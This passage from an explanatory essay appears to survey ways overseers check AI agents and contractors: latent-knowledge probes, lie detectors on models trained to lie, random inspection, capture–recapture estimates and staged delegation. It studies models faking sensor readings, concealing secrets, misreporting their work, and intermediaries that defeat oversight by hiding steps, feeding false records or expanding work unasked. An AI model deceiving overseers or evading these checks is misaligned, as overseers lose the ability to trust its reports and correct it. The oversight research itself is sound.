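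The researchers trained a model to predict the readings, then tried to use its internal activity to tell real successes from faked ones. They had 5,000 simple programs in which tampering was impossible, so the readings were reliable. They also had 20,000 harder programs with no true labels, and a tenth of these programs faked all three readings. In one method, they trained a small classifier, called a *probe*, to recognise contradictory readings, which suggest a botched attempt at tampering. They then applied the probe to cases where all three readings looked good.

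Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond data, though the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close these methods came to a model trained on the true answers. In a more realistic dataset, the task was to tell whether programs that passed all their tests were actually correct. The simple baselines beat the special methods there, and nothing came close to a model trained on the true answers.

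Later work has had some success with models that conceal facts. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. The best way to expose the secret was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models trained by their developers to censor politically sensitive topics. On 90 questions about these topics, a censored model could classify its own answers as true or false almost as well as an uncensored one, but no technique eliminated the false answers.

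These results are encouraging because Casademunt and colleagues did not implant the concealment themselves, and implanted concealment may be unusually easy to remove. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites evidence that further training on harmless, unrelated data erases most behaviours that researchers have trained into test models.

The most demanding recent test, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), gave less encouraging results. It compared lie detectors on models instructed to lie and models trained to lie, using *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements correctly identified as honest. Guessing scores 50 per cent on this measure.

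| Type of detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's statements | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Answers to unrelated follow-up questions | 85% | 50% |

A separate AI judge that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 82 per cent. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where that reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favours such a judge. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though weaker signals may still help an audit.

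Suppose an agent reports that it confirmed all 412 valves and is lying about 41 of them. A detector that is right 65 per cent of the time, for both lies and honest statements, would flag about 157 confirmations, of which 27 would be lies. A flag is therefore a poor basis for accusing anybody, but 17 per cent of the flagged confirmations are lies, compared with 10 per cent overall, so the flags help the official decide whom to phone first.

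To use these methods, an overseer needs access to the right model and some cases with known answers. Probes also require access to the model's internal activity. In the military case, Anthropic can examine Claude's internals but can't see the classified files Claude read. Central Command has those files but presumably can't examine the internals. In a team of agents, questioning the lead agent may reveal nothing, because only the matching agent had any sign that it was guessing. No method can extract from an AI system what the caretaker told only the crew.

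### Random inspection and independent channels

Checking a few real outcomes avoids most of these difficulties. The overseer picks completed actions at random, has someone outside the chain find out what happened, and compares the findings with the record. This requires a complete list of actions and a way to reach the people affected. Khan and Gopal's survey of air strikes in Iraq is the strongest example among the earlier cases, although they tried to visit the site of every strike in three areas instead of a random sample.

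How much a phone survey of thirty households a month can find depends mainly on how common the error is.

| Share of sampled households wrongly cut off | Chance of finding at least one in a month (30 calls) | Chance in six months (180 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 16% |

If an overseer makes 180 calls and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of problems could still be as high as about 1.7 per cent. Inspection therefore suits frequent, moderate harms much better than rare disasters. Audit penalties are meant instead to change what a contractor gains from errors.

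A contractor that controls the list can defeat the survey. If 10 per cent of jobs go wrong and the contractor leaves half of the bad ones off, even a random sample of the rest will show an error rate of about 5.3 per cent. Advance notice also weakens the survey, because crews can take more care on days when they expect a visit. The department should draw the sample itself, from its own orders and after the work is done, and include the flats next door.

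An *independent channel*, such as a phone line straight to the city's ombudsman, lets people report harm without going through the contractor. With two channels, an overseer can also estimate how many incidents neither received, using *capture–recapture*, a method ecologists developed for counting animals. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

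Suppose the contractor reports 60 wrong disconnections in a year, the ombudsman receives 90, and 18 appear on both lists. The two lists cover 132 different incidents, made up of 42 known only to the contractor, 72 known only to the ombudsman and the 18 in both. Of the ombudsman's 90 cases, the contractor reported 18, or 20 per cent. If the contractor reported 20 per cent of all incidents too, its 60 reports imply a total of 300:

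60 × 90 / 18 = 300

Subtracting the 132 known incidents leaves 168 that nobody reported. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* applies the same reasoning to deaths in official and church records, and calculates the missing cases directly by multiplying the two "only" groups and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 42 × 72 / 18 = 168. With just 18 matches the estimate is rough, and a simple 95 per cent confidence interval for the total runs from about 200 to 400.

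Estimating all cases from the ombudsman's cases assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a report to one does not make a report to the other more or less likely. If the ombudsman forwards complaints to the contractor, who then logs them, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes a similar link in Norway, where news of a workplace death that reaches the police and labour inspectors may also prompt a doctor to record the death as work-related. If tenants who have complained to the contractor see no point in ringing the ombudsman, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high.

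Bias can arise even if neither channel affects the other, because some incidents are easier to notice than others. In the next example, the totals are the same as before, and the two channels are independent among long outages and among short ones.

| | True number | Contractor | Ombudsman | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long outages | 100 | 40 | 40 | 16 | 100 |
| Short outages | 500 | 20 | 50 | 2 | 500 |
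| All together | 600 | 60 | 90 | 18 | 300 |

The combined figures miss half of the incidents because long outages tend to appear on both lists and short ones on neither. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right total, but only if the overseer knows which differences matter and has enough matches in each group. Two matches are far too few in practice. The estimate still omits incidents that had no chance of appearing on a list, such as a strike that leaves no survivors to report it.

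Two lists are not enough to test whether the lists are independent, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. But adding sources does not guarantee independence. In *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, a study of whooping cough, every source depended on the others, so the researchers had to model the links between each pair.

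Matching errors also distort the estimate. If the contractor's records omit flat numbers and the department recognises only 14 of the 18 shared cases, the estimate rises from 300 to 386. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* describes this problem in a comparison of official death records for 2015 with The Counted, a list of killings based on news reports. The researchers could not match 95 of the list's 1,086 cases. They assumed that the official records had classified these correctly as often as the matched cases, so they added 43 of the 95 to the overlap.

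A contractor that runs both phone lines controls the overlap between them, so it can make the estimate worthless. A monitoring group that copies its cases from a government database also invalidates the estimate, though by accident. The estimate is most useful when the two channels rely on different people, but even then the count of 132 known incidents is more reliable than the estimate of 300.

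### Delegating less until results are known

An overseer who cannot learn enough from any of these methods can restrict what intermediaries do. The overseer can allow only reversible actions, start them on a small scale, and expand them only after the results are known.

Reversibility is hard to judge. A crew that closes the wrong valve can reopen it in minutes, but only once somebody notices the mistake, and reopening it does not make up for two days without water. Farquhar and colleagues add that limits on risky actions work only in well-understood settings, where designers know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to reach the same result. For example, an agent that cannot delete a file may still be able to overwrite it.

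Trials delay the savings from automation. Suppose results take three months to arrive, so the city tries its AI system on 40 orders a month for four months before going up to 412 a month. It forgoes 1,488 automated orders. If each would have saved £20, the delay costs about £30,000 whether or not the system is sound. If the system is faulty and gets one order in ten wrong, the trial spares about 149 households a wrong disconnection. Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how much harm each wrong disconnection does and how likely a fault is.

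| Cost of one wrong disconnection | The trial is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|
| £200 | 100%, so never |
| £1,000 | 20% |
| £10,000 | 2% |

The calculation assumes that the trial would expose the fault. If one order in ten is wrong, 160 trial orders would include about 16 wrong disconnections, which are hard to miss if someone phones every household. But if only one in a hundred is wrong, there is a 20 per cent chance that the trial would include none.

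The people who lose from a delay are often not the people it protects. For the city, the loss is staff time. But if a platform waited for perfect evidence before using a model that can read Burmese, its users would be left with the poor moderation they already had.

OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after several incidents, turned the failures into tests, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests after the Mythos 5 incident and announced on 1 October 2026 that it could resume most evaluation work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Neither case has a comparison showing what would have happened without the pause. AISI's pause probably also created some risk, because the government uses such tests to learn what new models can do.

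Intermediaries can undermine a trial by choosing where it takes place. If the contractor picks a district with few divided houses, the results will be excellent but provide little evidence about the rest of the city. An intermediary may also pass work to subcontractors or further agents, so the scale grows without anyone asking. The most dangerous version of the rule is to expand unless somebody reports a problem, since silence then counts as success. The city would do better to wait until someone outside the chain has confirmed how the trial cases turned out.

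| Method | What the overseer must still see | Best evidence | How a chain can defeat it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the steps | Each step, and enough of the world to forecast its value | Farquhar and colleagues: MONA stopped multi-step cheating in three artificial tasks | Hides steps, or supplies a forecaster who rewards the trick | Good strategies that nobody understands |
| Simulating the consequences | Some real results to check the simulator | Liang and colleagues: regret fell from 64% to 23% among 200 people | Supplies the simulator with false records | Building and checking the simulator |
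| Asking the AI system | The right model, and some cases with known answers | Cooney and colleagues: 50–65% accuracy on trained liars, 82% for a judge with an advantage | Splits the model from its files, or leaves the knowledge with people | False alarms and missed lies |
| Random inspection and independent channels | A complete list of actions, and people outside the chain | Khan and Gopal: a civilian-death rate 31 times the official one | Edits the list, warns the crews or controls both channels | Visits, calls and matching records |
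| Delegating less | Confirmed results from a small number of cases | Pauses at OpenAI and AISI, without a comparison | Picks easy cases, or expands unasked | Delay and lost benefits |
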